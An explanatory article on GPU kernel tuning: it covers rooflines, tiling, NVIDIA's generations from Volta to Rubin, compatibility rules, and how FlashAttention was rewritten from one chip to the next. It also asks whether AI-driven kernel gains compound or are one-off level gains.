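# Hardware turnover and the short shelf life of low-level performance optimizations

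## What is a kernel, and what does it mean to tune one?

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic in AI models, which is mostly matrix multiplication. NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind; AMD also makes GPUs, Google makes the TPU, and Meta makes the MTIA. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. Running a large model means running a series of kernels over and over.

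Two kernels can compute the same product on the same chip and differ in speed more than tenfold. The faster one is tuned to details of the chip, such as the size of its fast memory and the number of its processors. Those details change with each new chip, which the maker releases every year or two, and engineers then have to retune or rewrite much of the code. AI systems now do some of this low-level performance work, and it is an open question whether their gains build on each other or mostly arrive earlier than people would have produced them.

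People who train models seldom write kernels themselves. They work in a framework such as PyTorch, which passes each operation to a library of finished kernels, such as cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix multiplication. Reddi and Tschand explain in *Can LLMs Optimize GPU Performance?* that kernel code is compiled first to PTX, an instruction set that spans NVIDIA's chip generations (though some of its instructions stop working on newer chips), and then to SASS, the machine code of one architecture. They add that a model can run slower on an AMD or Intel chip simply because nobody has spent as many years tuning the libraries there. Yu, Zang and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* that speed and cost often depend more on the quality of the kernels than on the peak performance of the hardware, though they give no figure for this.

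### From main memory to the tensor cores

*How to Think About GPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* from Google DeepMind, describes a modern GPU as a set of cores for matrix multiplication attached to a stick of fast memory. NVIDIA calls these cores streaming multiprocessors, shortened here to "processors". The A100 has 108 and the H100 has 132. Each processor contains several tensor cores, which multiply small matrices.

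Memory comes in layers, and each layer closer to the tensor cores is smaller and faster. On an H100, the main memory holds 80 gigabytes, and a 50-megabyte cache serves all the processors. Each processor has its own shared memory, up to 228 kilobytes according to NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Hopper GPU Architecture* (the A100 had 164). Each also has 256 kilobytes of registers, the small slots from which arithmetic units traditionally take their numbers.

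To multiply matrix A by matrix B, the kernel cuts the result into blocks and gives each processor one block at a time. The processor copies a piece of A and a matching piece of B from main memory into its shared memory. The tensor cores multiply the two pieces and add the product to a running total. The processor repeats this with the next pair of pieces until it has worked through the whole length of the matrices, then writes the finished block to main memory. A good kernel fetches and multiplies at the same time, so that the next pieces are ready when the tensor cores finish the current ones.

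NVIDIA added tensor cores in 2017 because issuing an instruction had come to use far more energy than the arithmetic it performed. Patel and Chen (2025), in *NVIDIA Tensor Core Evolution*, put the energy of issuing one instruction at about 30 picojoules and that of a simple 16-bit operation at 1.5. A tensor core does a whole small matrix multiplication per instruction. With arithmetic this efficient, the remaining problem was supplying the data, and NVIDIA has changed how data reaches the tensor cores in each major generation since. On the first chips with tensor cores, data went from main memory into registers, then to shared memory, then back into registers. The A100 could copy data from main memory directly to shared memory. The H100 gained a dedicated copying unit, and its tensor cores can read their inputs straight from shared memory. Blackwell, the next generation, added a separate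 memory for the tensor cores and no longer keeps the matrices in registers. AMD's chips work on the same plan but use different names. AMD's *Tiling and reuse* calls the fast shared memory LDS.

### The roofline

*All About Rooflines*, in How To Scale Your Model, derives the shortest time a kernel could take from two quantities. The first is the number of arithmetic operations divided by the chip's peak arithmetic rate, and the second is the number of bytes to move divided by the memory bandwidth. If the chip overlaps arithmetic and data movement perfectly, the kernel takes as long as the larger of the two.

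Dividing a kernel's operations by the bytes it moves gives its arithmetic intensity. The chip has a matching ratio, peak arithmetic rate over bandwidth, and a kernel whose intensity falls below that ratio leaves arithmetic units idle however well an engineer writes it. The roofline is the resulting upper limit on speed:

attainable rate = the smaller of (peak rate) and (intensity × bandwidth)

NVIDIA's *A100 Datasheet* lists 312 trillion operations per second (312 TFLOPS) for 16-bit numbers and, for the 80-gigabyte version, a memory bandwidth of 2,039 gigabytes per second, which gives a ratio of 153 operations per byte. (The figure of 156 comes from rounding the bandwidth to 2 terabytes per second.) The 40-gigabyte version has slower memory and a ratio of 201. For the H100, NVIDIA lists 1,979 TFLOPS, a rate that applies only to matrices with zeros in a prescribed pattern. The rate for ordinary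 matrices is half that, and with a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second the ratio is 295.

In an example from NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*, multiplying an 8192-by-8192 matrix by an 8192-by-128 one has an intensity of 124 operations per byte, even if the chip loads every number only once. On the V100 of 2017, with a ratio of 139, the roofline allows 89% of peak. By the same arithmetic, the limit is 81% on the 80-gigabyte A100 and 42% on the H100. The H100 still finishes sooner because its bandwidth is higher, but more than half of its arithmetic capacity goes unused, and no schedule can change that without changing the calculation. If all the dimensions are 8192, the intensity rises to 2,730, far above any of these ratios.

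### A worked example with tiles

That count assumed that each number crosses from main memory once. For large matrices, this can't happen within a single processor, because an 8192-by-8192 matrix of 16-bit numbers takes up 134 megabytes and shared memory holds less than one megabyte. Kernels therefore work on tiles, which are blocks of a matrix small enough to fit in the chip's fast memory while the chip works on them.

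Take a square tile of the result, T numbers on a side. In each step the processor loads a piece of A that is T rows high and k columns wide, and a piece of B that is k rows high and T columns wide. That is 2Tk numbers, or 4Tk bytes at two bytes each. With them it does T × T × k multiplications and as many additions, so 2T²k operations. The ratio is

2T²k ÷ 4Tk = T/2 operations per byte.

The depth k cancels out, and only the side of the tile matters. A tile of 64 gives 32 operations per byte, and a tile of 128 gives 64. To keep the tensor cores busy from main memory alone, T/2 must reach the chip's ratio, so T must be at least 306 on the 80-gigabyte A100 and about 590 on the H100. The smallest sufficient tile nearly doubles from one chip to the next. (Against the 40-gigabyte A100 it grows by about half.)

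Nobody uses tiles that large on one processor. The running totals for a 306-by-306 tile, kept at 32 bits, would take up about 370 kilobytes, more than the registers of one A100 processor can hold. The most efficient tile NVIDIA lists for cuBLAS is 256 by 128. It allows only 85 operations per byte, yet large multiplications on an A100 get close to full speed with it.

The cache makes up the difference, because processors working on neighbouring tiles need many of the same rows and columns, and one can often find in the cache what another has already fetched. Suppose 108 processors work side by side on tiles of 256 by 128, arranged 9 by 12 to cover a block of 2304 by 1536. If the cache caught every repeated load, the intensity measured at main memory would be about 920. Real kernels fall between 85 and 920. The H100 adds another kind of sharing through clusters, which NVIDIA (2022) describes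 as groups of neighbouring processors that fetch and exchange data together. The doubling is best read as a measure of how much more reuse the H100 needs. A kernel can get that reuse from larger tiles or from better sharing between them, but a kernel written for the A100 does not use clusters until someone adds support for them.

The tutorial *CUDA Matrix Multiplication Optimization* includes a kernel that fetches its inputs from main memory without tiling. On an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU, the kernel reaches 1.72 TFLOPS, about 5% of the card's 35.58 TFLOPS peak.

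### The schedule

Tile size is one of the choices that make up a kernel's schedule, along with the order of the steps, where in memory each piece sits, and which steps overlap. Changing the schedule doesn't change the result, apart from small rounding differences. Tuning a kernel means looking for the schedule that runs fastest on a given chip for matrices of a given size. Engineers do this by hand or with an autotuner, a program that tries many schedules on the chip and keeps the fastest.

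A larger tile reuses more data but leaves fewer tiles to share out, so a small multiplication may not occupy every processor. Performance also depends on how evenly the tiles divide among the processors. In one of NVIDIA's examples, an A100 multiplies matrices whose result splits into exactly 108 tiles of 256 by 128, one per processor. Widening the result by half a percent, from 1536 columns to 1544, raises the count to 117 tiles. The chip processes 108 of them, then runs a second round for the other nine while 99 processors sit idle, which roughly doubles the time. An H100 could process all 117 in one round, assuming the same tiles and one per processor, but the original 108 would leave 24 of the H100's processors idle.

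The best schedule depends on the size of the problem as well as on the chip. *Why are CUDA kernels hard to optimize?* reports a study of low-precision matrix multiplication on eight GPU models from three vendors. On every high-performing GPU in the study, some matrix sizes ran near the theoretical peak while sizes right next to them ran at half of it or less. These were the vendors' own library kernels, at least in the post's example. Kernels have to be tuned again for each new GPU family, and operations that few customers use get less tuning.

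### Utilization and MFU

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a program achieves. The untiled kernel on the RTX 3090 reached 5%. Even excellent code can't reach 100%. How To Scale Your Model puts the usual ceiling at 80–85% of the stated peak for H100s and B200s, and at about 95% for TPUs. A kernel at 75% on an H100 is therefore close to the usual ceiling, though comparing it with the datasheet peak makes it look further from done.

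For a whole training run, engineers measure efficiency with model FLOPs utilization (MFU), which counts only the arithmetic that the model requires. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters trains on a million tokens a second, using 1,024 H100s. The model requires 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and the chips could do 1.01 × 10¹⁸, so the MFU is 41%. Many training programs discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. If this one repeated its entire forward pass, its chips would be doing about 55% of their peak arithmetic, but the MFU would still be 41%. Because MFU also falls when chips wait for the network or for one another, a kernel that runs twice as fast raises MFU but does not double it.

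### The chip generations

A chip generation is one architecture in a manufacturer's product line. The table lists NVIDIA's main data-centre generations since the first tensor cores, with figures for 16-bit arithmetic on ordinary matrices.

| Generation | Introduced | Chip | Processors | Peak (TFLOPS) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | 2017 | V100 | 80 | 125 | 0.9 | 139 |
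| Ampere | 2020 | A100 (80 GB) | 108 | 312 | 2.04 | 153 |
| Hopper | 2022 | H100 | 132 | 990 | 3.35 | 295 |
| Blackwell | 2024 | B200 | 148 | 2,250 | 8 | 281 |

Blackwell Ultra (GB300), a revision of Blackwell, followed in 2025. Rubin followed in 2026, and NVIDIA announced on November 17 that its first Rubin system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, had shipped.

The ratio in the last column jumped with Hopper and then fell slightly. The H200, a Hopper chip with faster memory, has a ratio of only about 206, based on the bandwidth in SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*. The growing need for reuse explains part of the retuning between the A100 and the H100, but not much of the retuning for Blackwell, where the bigger change was in how data reaches the tensor cores.

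NVIDIA has moved from releasing a new product every two or three years to releasing one every year. New architectures still come about two years apart, because the 2025 product revised an existing architecture. The yearly schedule may not hold. In *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, Shilov (2026) mentions rumours that a later rack design would slip from 2027 to 2028. NVIDIA called its roadmap "on track" in November.

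### Level gains and compounding

Suppose that AI systems make every kernel 30% faster this year. What that is worth in the long run depends on what happens next year. A level gain is a one-off rise in performance that leaves the later rate of growth unchanged. Compounding is the case in which the gains of one round make later rounds larger or faster. Imagine that performance would otherwise double every year, going 100, 200, 400, 800. With the 30% on top, the two cases look like this:

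- Level gain: 130, 260, 520, 1,040. The lead stays at 30%.
- Compounding, with each year's growth factor 10% above the last: 130, 286, 692, 1,842. The lead grows to 130%.

In the first case, if engineers would have found the same 30% a few months later, the lead lasts only until they catch up, and hardware turnover means it has to be won again on the next chip. All of these cases produce the same number in the first year, so a large speedup on a single chip doesn't show which one applies.

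## Why does a tuned kernel lose speed on the next chip?

A tuned kernel moved to a newer chip may fail to run, run well, or run but waste much of the chip's capacity. This last case is easy to overlook because the kernel usually still gets faster. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis*, tested the matrix instructions that A100 kernels use. These instructions reach over 95% of peak on the A100 but average only 62.9% on a Hopper chip. If those percentages hold for the peak rates of the A100 and the H100, the old instructions would go from about 296 TFLOPS to 623, roughly doubling in speed while leaving more than a third of the H100's arithmetic capacity unused.

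*The Tensor-Core Beamformer* (2025), a paper on a signal-processing library, reports a similar result. Code written for an older tensor-core interface reached about 65% of peak on the GH200, another Hopper chip. The test code loaded nothing from main memory, so slow memory can't explain the shortfall. Only Hopper's own matrix instruction, WGMMA, reaches full speed.

### The matrix instruction that lasted one generation

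A GPU runs many copies of a kernel's code at once, called threads, each on its own data. NVIDIA's chips run threads in groups of 32. With Hopper's WGMMA instruction, four groups (128 threads) start one large matrix multiplication and can do other work while the tensor cores finish it. A fast Hopper kernel is arranged around this instruction, with some threads fetching tiles and others starting the multiplications.

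NVIDIA replaced Hopper's WGMMA instruction with tcgen05 in Blackwell. According to *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025), a single group of 32 threads can issue tcgen05, so four groups no longer have to wait for one another, and one instruction finishes 2.9 to 11.2 times faster than on Hopper. It also keeps its running totals in Blackwell's new tensor memory rather than in registers, where WGMMA kept them. A kernel built on WGMMA does not run on Blackwell, even if recompiled, because the compiler has no equivalent instruction to translate to. Engineers have to replace the instruction and reorganize the code around it.

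Kernels that use WGMMA, which are the ones that get full speed out of Hopper, don't run on Blackwell. A plainer kernel written for the A100 still can, so in this case the more closely tuned kernel became unusable sooner. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball overstate the problem in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (SemiAnalysis, July 2026) when they write that Hopper's kernels don't run on Blackwell at all.

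### NVIDIA's compatibility rules

NVIDIA gives every chip a version number, called its compute capability. The A100 is 8.0, the H100 9.0, the B200 10.0, the GB300 10.3 and Rubin 10.7. A program can contain a kernel as machine code, as PTX (the intermediate code described earlier), or as both. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Compatibility Guide* (2026), machine code runs on chips with the same first number and an equal or higher second number, while ordinary PTX runs on any later chip because NVIDIA's driver translates it into that chip's machine code when the program runs. If the program contains neither compatible machine code nor compatible PTX, the kernel does not start.

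A kernel can fail to run on a newer chip without any visible error. In an example from NVIDIA, a small program containing only machine code for compute capability 7.5 runs on a card with compute capability 8.9. It prints the card's name and finishes normally, but the kernel's line of output is missing. A program with proper error checks would have reported that no usable kernel was available.

The rule for PTX has had exceptions since Hopper. NVIDIA classes some features, including WGMMA, as architecture-specific, and most of them concern the tensor cores. NVIDIA's *Compute Capabilities* warns that these features may change significantly on later chips or be missing from them. Code compiled to use them runs only on the exact compute capability it was compiled for, even in PTX form.

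With Blackwell, NVIDIA added an intermediate class of family-specific features, which it guarantees will work on related chips. The table shows how these rules apply to five data-centre chips.

| Form of the kernel | A100 (8.0) | H100 (9.0) | B200 (10.0) | GB300 (10.3) | Rubin (10.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine code for the A100 | runs | – | – | – | – |
| Ordinary PTX for the A100 | runs | runs | runs | runs | runs |
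| Architecture-specific PTX for the H100 | – | runs | – | – | – |
| Family-specific PTX for the B200 | – | – | runs | runs | runs |
| Architecture-specific PTX for the B200 | – | – | runs | – | – |

The GB300 is only a revision of Blackwell, and an engineer can often fix the problem in the last row by recompiling the same source code for the family. NVIDIA's *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 8.8* lists most forms of the tcgen05 multiplication as family features, with exceptions such as some 4-bit multiplications of sparse matrices (those with zeros in a prescribed pattern). The family doesn't include consumer Blackwell chips, which have version 12.0. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) lists tcgen05 as unsupported on one of them, the GB203.

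Most developers never deal with this because they call libraries that include separate code for each chip generation. An old copy of cuBLAS still runs on a new chip because it includes ordinary PTX, whereas an old hand-written kernel might not start. But the old library doesn't make full use of the chip, and NVIDIA strongly recommends upgrading it because new tensor-core instructions need different optimizations.

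### Data movement and the balance of the chip

NVIDIA kept Hopper's copying unit, the Tensor Memory Accelerator (TMA), on Blackwell and Rubin, so kernels that use it can keep that part of their design. On the A100, each thread works out the address of its small piece of a tile and issues its own copy. With TMA, one thread requests the whole tile, and the unit works out the addresses and copies the data. Each request takes about 170 clock cycles before any data moves, and the older method can still be better for small or scattered pieces.

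The older method works on every later chip, but it has fallen further behind TMA. *When and Why to Use TMA* (Bose, Avalos Baddouh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in matrix multiplications with shapes taken from Llama and DeepSeek models, using the best tile size for each version. The median speedup from TMA was 1.24× on the H100 and 2.12× on the B200. The gap grew because the tensor cores had become much faster, while copying by individual threads had not.

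Bose and colleagues also found that the general rules for choosing between the methods still held on the B200, but the sizes at which one starts to outperform the other changed. An engineer's understanding of when TMA helps therefore remains useful, but thresholds written into the code become outdated.

Something similar happened in NVIDIA's own library. A scan computes the running totals of a long list, which takes so little arithmetic that memory bandwidth sets its speed. NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Adds Windows on Arm Support* describes a scan rewritten around TMA for Blackwell, a chip the company introduced in 2024. The new version uses up to 92% of the chip's memory bandwidth. The earlier version gave correct results but used only up to about 50%.

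To use tensor memory, a Blackwell kernel has to reserve space in it, copy the finished totals out and release the space. PTX has separate instructions for these steps. An A100 kernel contains none of them, so changing its settings won't make it use tensor memory.

The ratio of compute to memory bandwidth can also fall. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists Rubin at 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, which works out to 182 operations per byte, down from 281 on the B200. A 16-bit kernel therefore needs less data reuse to keep Rubin's tensor cores busy, so tiles that were too small for the B200 may be large enough again.

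Attention, the operation that relates the words of a text to one another, shows another shift. Its kernels alternate matrix multiplications with exponentials, which a separate unit calculates. Compared with the first Blackwell chips, Rubin calculates exponentials four times as fast at 16 bits, but only twice as fast at 32 bits. A Blackwell kernel that uses 32-bit exponentials gets half of the available improvement until someone changes it. (Each generation since the A100 has brought a new version of FlashAttention, the best-known family of attention kernels.)

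### New number formats and old constants

Hopper added tensor-core support for 8-bit numbers (FP8), and Blackwell added support for 6-bit and 4-bit numbers (FP6 and FP4). Narrower numbers take less memory, and tensor cores multiply them faster. Luo and colleagues found FP8 nearly twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic on Hopper. The gap is much wider on Rubin, whose peak training rates are 4,000 TFLOPS at 16 bits, 17,500 in FP8 and 35,000 in NVFP4, NVIDIA's version of FP4. A 16-bit kernel running at its peak rate on Rubin would reach 11% of the NVFP4 rate.

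Whether a 16-bit kernel wastes a newer chip's 4-bit hardware depends on the model. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so changing the format affects the results far more than changing the schedule does. To limit the error, Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, gives each block of 16 numbers a shared scale factor. The kernel has to load these factors in time to use them, so converting a 16-bit kernel takes more than changing the declared type of its numbers.

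Constants are easier to fix. Suppose a kernel computes tiles of 128 by 256 and fetches its inputs in slices 64 numbers deep. At two bytes per number, a pair of slices takes up

(128 + 256) × 64 × 2 bytes = 48 kilobytes.

According to NVIDIA, one block of threads can use at most 163 kilobytes of shared memory on the A100, 227 on the H100 and B200, and 327 on Rubin. If the kernel needs shared memory for nothing else, three pairs fit on the A100, four on the H100 and B200, and six on Rubin. Holding more pairs lets the kernel request data earlier, so it can keep computing through a longer wait for memory. That wait grew from 566 clock cycles on the A100 to 656 on the Hopper chip that Luo and colleagues measured. If an engineer wrote the number three into the kernel for the A100, the kernel will still hold three pairs on every later chip, even where four or six would be faster.

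### Rubin runs Blackwell's kernels

The move from Blackwell to Rubin was much easier. Ibarra and colleagues report that Rubin can run Blackwell kernels from all the important kernel libraries, including NVIDIA's CUTLASS and DeepGEMM. This agrees with NVIDIA's rules, which place Rubin in the same family as the B200. Ibarra and colleagues expect bring-up, the work of getting a model to run correctly and fast on a chip new to its operator, to go far more smoothly than it did on Blackwell. Engineers can start with working kernels and spend their time on tuning.

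This is an exception to the pattern of rewriting, but Ibarra and colleagues write that top speed will still take tuning and rewriting. For example, many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. Before TMA can fetch an expert's weights, it needs a descriptor, a small record of where the matrix is and how it is laid out. On Blackwell, a kernel rewrites the descriptor in memory and waits each time it switches experts. Rubin lets the kernel pass the new address with the copy instruction, so one descriptor can serve all the experts, but a reused Blackwell kernel keeps rewriting the descriptor.

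Rubin also has more on-chip memory. Its shared memory grows from 228 to 328 kilobytes, but only in a mode that the kernel has to select. Tensor memory grows from 512 to 576 columns, and a new kernel can keep scale factors in the extra columns, separate from the running totals. Blackwell kernels have to fit both into 512 columns and time their loads carefully. Rubin also lets one kernel start on parts of another's output as they become ready, while on Blackwell the second kernel waits until every block of the first has finished.

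The largest unused gains may come from chip features that require changes to the model's data as well as the kernel. One new mode stores each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight values. Each block of 512 weights shares one 64-bit table, which brings the total to 3 + 64/512 = 3.125 bits per weight. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up about 1,094 gigabytes in this format, compared with 1,488 at 4.25 bits per weight. When a model serves few users at a time, its speed is limited by reading the weights, so the smaller format could make it faster. Using the mode requires converting the weights, checking that the model still works well and writing new kernels.

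Another feature drops two of every four attention scores and doubles the speed of the multiplication that follows. As of July, no tuned kernels supported it, and NVIDIA had published no data on how much accuracy it loses.

NVIDIA's own software was also unfinished at that point. The *CUDA Toolkit Release Notes* (2026) for a July preview, the first to support Rubin, list architecture-specific optimizations as "incomplete or disabled" and forbid developers to publish performance measurements made with the preview. Ibarra and colleagues did not yet have direct access to the chip, so they could not measure how much speed reused kernels lose, although Rubin was already well ahead of Blackwell in early results.

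The shelf life of a kernel depends partly on the chip maker's decisions. NVIDIA dropped Hopper's WGMMA instructions after one generation but kept Blackwell's tcgen05 instructions for a second. Feynman, the architecture after Rubin, will probably break compatibility again, because its version number starts with 14, which puts it outside the Blackwell family. Ibarra and colleagues expect engineers to rewrite many kernels for it, as they did between Hopper and Blackwell.

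XPU.pub's *Ain't Too Proud* reports that AMD cut the thread groups in its MI455X from 64 threads to 32, the size NVIDIA uses, and added a data mover similar to TMA. AMD also removed a 256-megabyte cache and enlarged others. Some of the scheduling assumptions in kernels tuned for the previous AMD chip therefore no longer hold, but kernel designs written for NVIDIA's chips are easier to carry over.

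### When the model changes and the chip does not

A new model can make a kernel obsolete on the same chip. TileRT, a system for generating a model's output very quickly, is an extreme case. Ordinary systems launch thousands of separate kernels. Each launch takes time, and many of the kernels write intermediate results to main memory for the next one to read. TileRT compiles the whole output-generating part of a model into one kernel that stays on the GPU. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) explains that TileRT's developers have to settle the schedule for a particular model in advance, including tile sizes and the division of work among threads. For the model GLM-5.1, they gave one of eight GPUs the separate job of selecting the parts of the text that the attention calculation will use.

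On eight B200s, TileRT produced 340 tokens per second for a single user with long prompts. The best earlier result in the benchmark was 181, on a much larger GB300 system. But TileRT handles only one request at a time, and its schedule fits one model design. If a new model uses a different attention mechanism or routes tokens to experts differently, much of the schedule becomes useless. In August, TileRT's public version supported GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and SemiAnalysis had already retired GLM-5.1 from its main benchmark because it was a generation old. Xiaomi and Z.ai still run TileRT in production, which suggests that a short-lived kernel can be worth writing.

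## What did attention kernels keep from one chip to the next?

FlashAttention, an open-source family of attention kernels, went through four versions between 2022 and 2026, covering three generations of NVIDIA chips. Its developers described the design changes each time and reported utilization for every version, though they published the first version's figure only with the second. That makes FlashAttention the best-documented case of a kernel moving from chip to chip. The method of calculation is nearly the same in all four versions, but most of the code around it is new.

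### Attention without the full table of scores

Attention lets each token use information from other tokens. For every token, the model produces a query, a key and a value, each a list of typically 64 or 128 numbers (the length is called the head dimension). The kernel multiplies a token's query with every key to get one score per key. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives weights that add up to 1. The token's output is the weighted average of the values. A model does this separately in many "heads", each with its own queries, keys and values.

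The scores take up far more memory than the queries, keys or values. For a text of 8,192 tokens and a head dimension of 128, one head's queries, keys and values each take up 2 megabytes at 16-bit precision, while its 8,192 by 8,192 table of scores takes up 134 megabytes. Standard implementations wrote this table to main memory, read it back for the softmax, wrote out the resulting weights and read those back for the final multiplication.

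*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoided storing the table. Its kernel loads tiles of queries, keys and values into shared memory, calculates their scores, uses the scores to update the output, and then discards them. In training, the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model, also needs the scores, and the kernel recalculates them instead of saving them. In a test on an A100 with a medium-sized GPT-2 model, this increased arithmetic by 13% but cut main-memory traffic from 40.3 gigabytes to 4.4 and running time from 41.7 milliseconds to 7.3.

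### The running softmax

Softmax seems to rule out working in tiles, because each weight depends on the sum over the whole row of scores. The kernel gets around this with a running softmax, which Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, credits to a 2018 paper by Maxim Milakov and Natalia Gimelshein. For each query, the kernel keeps the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials so far (ℓ) and an unfinished output (O). Subtracting m from every score keeps the exponentials from growing too large for the number format. When a new tile of scores arrives, the kernel updates all three:

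m_new = the larger of m_old and the largest score in the tile

ℓ_new = e^(m_old − m_new) × ℓ_old + the sum of e^(score − m_new)

O_new = e^(m_old − m_new) × O_old + the sum of e^(score − m_new) × value

After the last tile, it divides O by ℓ. The factor e^(m_old − m_new) corrects the earlier results whenever a larger score turns up.

A small example is easier to follow with powers of 2 in place of e. Suppose the first tile has scores 1 and 3, with values 10 and 20. Then m is 3, ℓ is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and O is 0.25 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 22.5. The second tile has scores 4 and 2, with values 30 and 40. The maximum rises to 4, so the kernel halves the old results:

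- ℓ = 0.5 × 1.25 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.875
- O = 0.5 × 22.5 + 1 × 30 + 0.25 × 40 = 51.25

The output is 51.25 ÷ 1.875 = 27.3. Calculating all four weights at once gives the same answer (820 ÷ 30).

Dao and colleagues also calculated the method's memory traffic. For N tokens, a head dimension of d and a fast memory of size M, it grows in proportion to N²d²/M, while standard attention's traffic grows with N² once the text is long. They proved that no exact method can do fundamentally better for every size of fast memory. M is the only term in the formula that depends on the chip, which helps explain why nobody has had to replace the method on later chips. But they warned in 2022 that the code implementing it might not transfer from one GPU architecture to another.

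### Two versions for the A100

FlashAttention came out in May 2022, two years after the A100. Dao reported a year later that it reached only 25–40% of the chip's peak throughput, while well-tuned matrix multiplications reach 80–90%. His FlashAttention-2, released in July 2023, reached 50–73% on the same chip, mostly by dividing up the work differently.

One change was to do less arithmetic outside the tensor cores. An A100 can perform 312 trillion matrix operations per second at 16 bits but only 19.5 trillion ordinary operations at 32 bits, so an ordinary operation takes as long as 16 matrix operations. Version 1 divided by ℓ after every tile, while version 2 divides only once, at the end.

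Version 1 also assigned each head to a single block of threads. With one long text and 16 heads, that would leave 92 of the A100's 108 processors idle. Version 2 splits each head's queries among several processors. Dao credits this idea to Phil Tillet, who had used it in a version written in Triton, a higher-level language for kernels. Within a block, version 1 split the keys and values among groups of threads, which then had to add up their partial results through shared memory. Version 2 splits the queries instead, so each group finishes its own rows of the output.

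In training runs with GPT-style models, version 2 reached up to 225 TFLOPS per A100, which Dao reports as an MFU of 72%. (He counted every score, although these models use only about half of them, so a stricter count would be lower.)

None of these changes needed a hardware feature that the A100 lacked in 2020, so the chip could have run attention this fast three years before anyone wrote the code. By then, NVIDIA had already introduced the H100.

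### Version 2 on the H100, and version 3

Dao ran version 2 on the H100 without changing it and measured up to 335 TFLOPS, or 34% of peak. The H100's peak rate is 3.2 times the A100's, but the kernel ran only about 1.5 times as fast as its best A100 result of 230 TFLOPS. (The comparison is rough, because the H100 figure includes the backward pass and the A100 figure does not.)

The older matrix instructions explain part of the shortfall, since they reach only about 63% of peak on Hopper. If they were the only cause, a kernel that reached 73% of peak on the A100 should still have reached nearly half of peak on the H100. In *FlashAttention-3*, Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024) attribute more of the shortfall to the design of version 2, which mostly loads, multiplies and computes softmax in sequence, with little explicit overlap. Hopper has separate units that can do these things at the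 same time.

FlashAttention-3, published in July 2024, uses Hopper's WGMMA instruction and its TMA copying unit. Some threads only load tiles, and others only do the calculations. The calculating threads form groups of 128, and one group computes its softmax while the tensor cores multiply matrices for another. In one test, this overlap raised the speed from 570 TFLOPS to between 620 and 640.

Each group also starts multiplying its next tile before it has finished the softmax of the current one. In a separate test, the full kernel ran at 661 TFLOPS. It dropped to 582 without the overlap inside each group and to 570 without the split between loading and calculating threads.

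In its paper, version 3 reached up to 740 TFLOPS, or 75% of peak. Its forward pass was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as version 2's, as Dao had predicted a year earlier for a kernel that used the new instructions. *Optimizing Attention for Modern Hardware* (Dao, 2026) gives a later best result of 840 TFLOPS, or 85% of peak, which is about as fast as any kernel gets on an H100. Version 4's 71% on Blackwell may also improve after its paper.

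Version 3 did less well with 8-bit numbers. Hopper's tensor cores multiply them twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, but the kernel only sped up from 740 TFLOPS to almost 1,200, around 60% of the higher peak. Converting the data to the layout that the 8-bit instructions require takes extra work. The exponentials in the softmax also take as long as before, and on Blackwell they slowed the 16-bit kernel too.

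### The exponentials become a bottleneck

For a tile of 128 queries by 128 keys with a head dimension of 128, the kernel does two matrix multiplications, one to compute the scores and one to combine the values. Each takes 2 × 128 × 128 × 128 operations, so the pair takes about 8.4 million. The tensor cores in each streaming multiprocessor do 4,096 operations per clock cycle on the Hopper H100 and 8,192 on the Blackwell B200. The tile also needs 128 × 128 = 16,384 exponentials, which a separate unit in each multiprocessor calculates at 16 per cycle on both chips.

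| Clock cycles per tile | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplications | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Exponentials | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Total if one follows the other | 3,072 | 2,048 |
| Total if they overlap perfectly | 2,048 | 1,024 |

If the matrix multiplications and exponentials don't overlap, doubling the matrix speed makes the tile only 1.5 times as fast, and the B200's tensor cores are idle half of the time. With perfect overlap, the tile can run twice as fast, but any delay in the exponentials then delays the tensor cores too, whereas on the H100 the exponentials could take twice as long before they delayed anything.

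*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) makes this calculation for the B200 and finds a different bottleneck in the backward pass, where moving data in and out of shared memory takes 3,328 cycles per tile, compared with 2,560 for the matrix work and 1,024 for the exponentials. Shared memory on the B200 delivers 128 bytes per cycle to each processor, the same as on Hopper.

These estimates leave out some of the work, such as finding the maximum of each row, but they show why moving version 3 to Blackwell would have taken more than switching to new instructions. Version 3 can't run on the B200 because NVIDIA removed WGMMA.

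### How version 4 gets around it

Version 4 keeps the alternation between two tiles but rebuilds it around Blackwell's tensor memory. Four threads share a row of scores on Hopper and combine their results, while each thread on Blackwell handles a full row of 128 scores. Two groups of 128 threads do the softmax for two tiles, and the kernel keeps them from calculating exponentials at the same time. A third group rescales the unfinished outputs so the softmax groups don't have to stop to do it, and a fourth drives the tensor cores and the copying unit.

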